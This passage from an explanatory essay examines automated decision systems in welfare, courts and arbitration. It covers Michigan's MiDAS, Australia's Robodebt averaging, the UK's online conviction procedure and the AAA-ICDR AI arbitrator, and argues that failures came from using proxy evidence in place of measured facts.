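The agency reversed a finding whenever the employer did not supply weekly figures, so some of the people in the averaging cases may still have worked while claiming. But a large part of the investigators' error rate came from a rule they had no good reason to trust, and having a person apply that rule added little protection.

The system made errors for almost two years before it was stopped. Many people never saw the notices, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer opened, and some learned what had happened only when the state took their tax refund. Claimants' lawyers sued, reporters investigated, and in February 2016 the state's auditor published a critical report (FOX 17, *State audit shows UIA computer failures*, 2016). Some of those affected won a $20 million settlement from the state after waiting nearly nine years, according to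 the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran until November 2019. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

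The department had compared tax records with people's declared income for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Staff reviewed the files that looked most suspicious, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to state exactly what it had paid and when. The department did not demand money back until these checks were complete.

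Robodebt was meant to remove most of that work. The plan was to process 866,857 mismatches from three years of records, mainly online. People had to disprove the debts themselves, which could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total from the tax office, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in which the employer said the person had worked, which was often the whole year.

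An invented example shows how this creates a debt from nothing. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She reports everything correctly. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in each of them, including the 13 in which she had no work:

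Benefit the software thinks she was due: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100 a fortnight

Supposed debt: 13 × (500 − 100) = A$5,200

A penalty of 10 per cent could add another A$520. The arithmetic is correct, but the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight. By late January 2017, averaging had been used to calculate the debts of 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

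Australia's errors became public almost at once, unlike those in Michigan, which people struggled to discover. The department's lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Within four months of the online launch, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and said in 2017 that he was satisfied with the scheme's rules. Averaging stopped only after two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General advised that the debts had no basis.

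The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The Royal Commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

Adding staff did not fix Robodebt. The manual version that staff ran in 2015 had also relied on yearly tax data. When the website failed, the department hired large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but it kept averaging people's income. Before 2015, people were protected by the officer's duty to find out what they had really earned, and hiring new staff did not restore that duty.

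The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than a ban. It wanted departments to tell people in plain language when software was making a decision, give them a clear way to have it reviewed, and publish the rules so that outside experts could check them. It also recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes.

### What carries over to courts

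These error rates do not carry over to courts, because both agencies accused people, decided whether the accusations were true and collected the money. In Michigan, a fund that held penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. A court is supposed to be independent of the prosecutor, who must prove the case before the court punishes anyone, and hearings are usually public.

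But courts face some of the same difficulties. Many crimes, like fraud, depend on what the accused intended, which a mismatch between two records can't prove. In minor cases, many defendants also never respond. England's Single Justice Procedure allows a magistrate to convict someone who never answers the letter charging them. The magistrate must still be satisfied by the evidence, which is more than MiDAS required, but software that treated silence as an admission would repeat Michigan's mistake and give people criminal records. A right of appeal protects only people who know about the decision and understand the reasons for it.

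### Conviction by website

The UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created an automatic online conviction for minor offences in England and Wales. *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2022), a briefing by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, traces the idea to an earlier bill that lapsed when the government called an election in 2017.

Until then, a magistrate had to convict and sentence even defendants who wanted to plead guilty to such an offence, though the magistrate could do this on paper. Under the new procedure, a website does both if the offence cannot lead to prison. The software only has to confirm that the offence is on the list and that the defendant has accepted the standard penalty.

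*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the UK procedure's legal basis into force in November 2023. Nobody can be convicted under the procedure until further regulations name the offences and penalties, and the Ministry of Justice published a draft of these in 2024. The procedure has no public results to compare with Michigan's, so any judgment has to rest on its design.

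The design avoids Michigan's worst feature, because someone who ignores the letter is not convicted automatically but has the case sent to a magistrate in the ordinary way. The most likely error is a guilty plea from someone who is innocent or has a defence they don't know about. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022) objected that the whole case could be completed without any court involvement. A magistrate reading the papers might notice that the facts do not amount to an offence, but the website accepts the plea without that check. The Act lets a magistrates' court set aside an unjust conviction afterwards, but someone has to realise that it is unjust and ask.

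If speeding were on the list, Dana could settle her case on her phone in a few minutes by accepting the standard penalty. To ask for a smaller fine because of her mother's heart attack, she would have to turn down the quick option and wait for a magistrate. That is a fair choice if the website explains it clearly, but a frightened or busy person might still accept the penalty without learning that her reason could have reduced the fine.

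### An arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. Eric Posner suggested in his April 2026 lecture that AI might spread in arbitration before it does in courts, the University of Chicago Law School reports. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025.

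The system handles construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and rely only on documents. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, points out that relying only on documents excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

In a case before the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator, the two sides submit their arguments. The software summarises them, and each side can say whether the summary is right. The software then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award, according to a summary sheet from the AAA-ICDR (2025). The process is therefore not fully automated, despite the system's name. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's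 note from May, describes the system as still limited to a narrow set of cases.

Checking the summary with both sides is a useful safeguard because they know the dispute and have good reason to object if the software has missed their best point. Claimants in Michigan and Australia had no proper chance to do this. The parties do not get the same chance to correct the draft's reasoning, however, so that depends on the human arbitrator. It would help to know how much the arbitrator changes. If almost every draft goes out unchanged, the software may be excellent, or the arbitrator may have stopped reading closely. Errors could also stay hidden for a long time, because awards are usually private and American courts rarely overturn one merely because the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong.

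### Measuring a fact or guessing it

The systems that worked differed from those that failed most clearly in the question each had to answer and the evidence it had. The software that failed was no less sophisticated than the software that worked. A speed camera is a simple machine, and the federal court in Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

| System | Question | Evidence the software uses |
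|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Is the heart in a rhythm that needs a shock? | The heart's electrical signal |
| Speed camera | Was the car above the limit? | The car's measured speed |
| MiDAS | Did the claimant mislead the agency on purpose? | Mismatched records and a multiple-choice form |
| Robodebt | What did the person earn in each fortnight? | A total for a longer period, divided evenly |
| Online conviction | Did the defendant commit the offence? | The defendant's own plea |

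Defibrillators and cameras measure the relevant fact or something very close to it, whereas the two benefit systems used a substitute and treated it as the fact. Employers' weekly pay records, which compliance officers used to request, would have supplied much of the evidence Robodebt lacked, and a better model could not have made up for its absence.

Both benefit systems also recorded a debt when people did not reply, although people fail to reply for many reasons, such as moving house. The systems gave people little to check. Robodebt's notices, for example, did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. By contrast, Baltimore's driver had photographs of his stationary car, and a defibrillator stores the trace so a cardiologist can look at it afterwards.

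Having a person somewhere in the process does not distinguish the two groups. Investigators handled more than a third of the Michigan findings in the final review, staff ran the first version of Robodebt, and an officer was supposed to approve Baltimore's tickets. The desire for revenue doesn't fully explain the difference either, since speed cameras raise plenty of money and still seem to reduce crashes.

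Five systems are too few to prove a rule, and they are famous for different reasons. Scandals are also more likely to attract inquiries than successes are. Suppose 10 of 100 automated systems fail badly, and officials investigate five of them but only two of the 90 that work. Five of the seven published investigations will then describe a disaster, and a reader might conclude that most automation fails even though 90 per cent of it works. Badly run human offices may also escape the scrutiny that a faulty computer attracts. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had returned fraud findings to trained staff, administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of all the cases they heard. People appeal mainly when they think the agency is wrong, so its overall error rate was surely lower, but nobody held a public inquiry into those decisions.

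Some failures never become scandals. In August 2015 officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). The agency's final review covered only findings that nobody had appealed, which had looked correct until then. An agency that wants to know its error rate has to recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody complained about.
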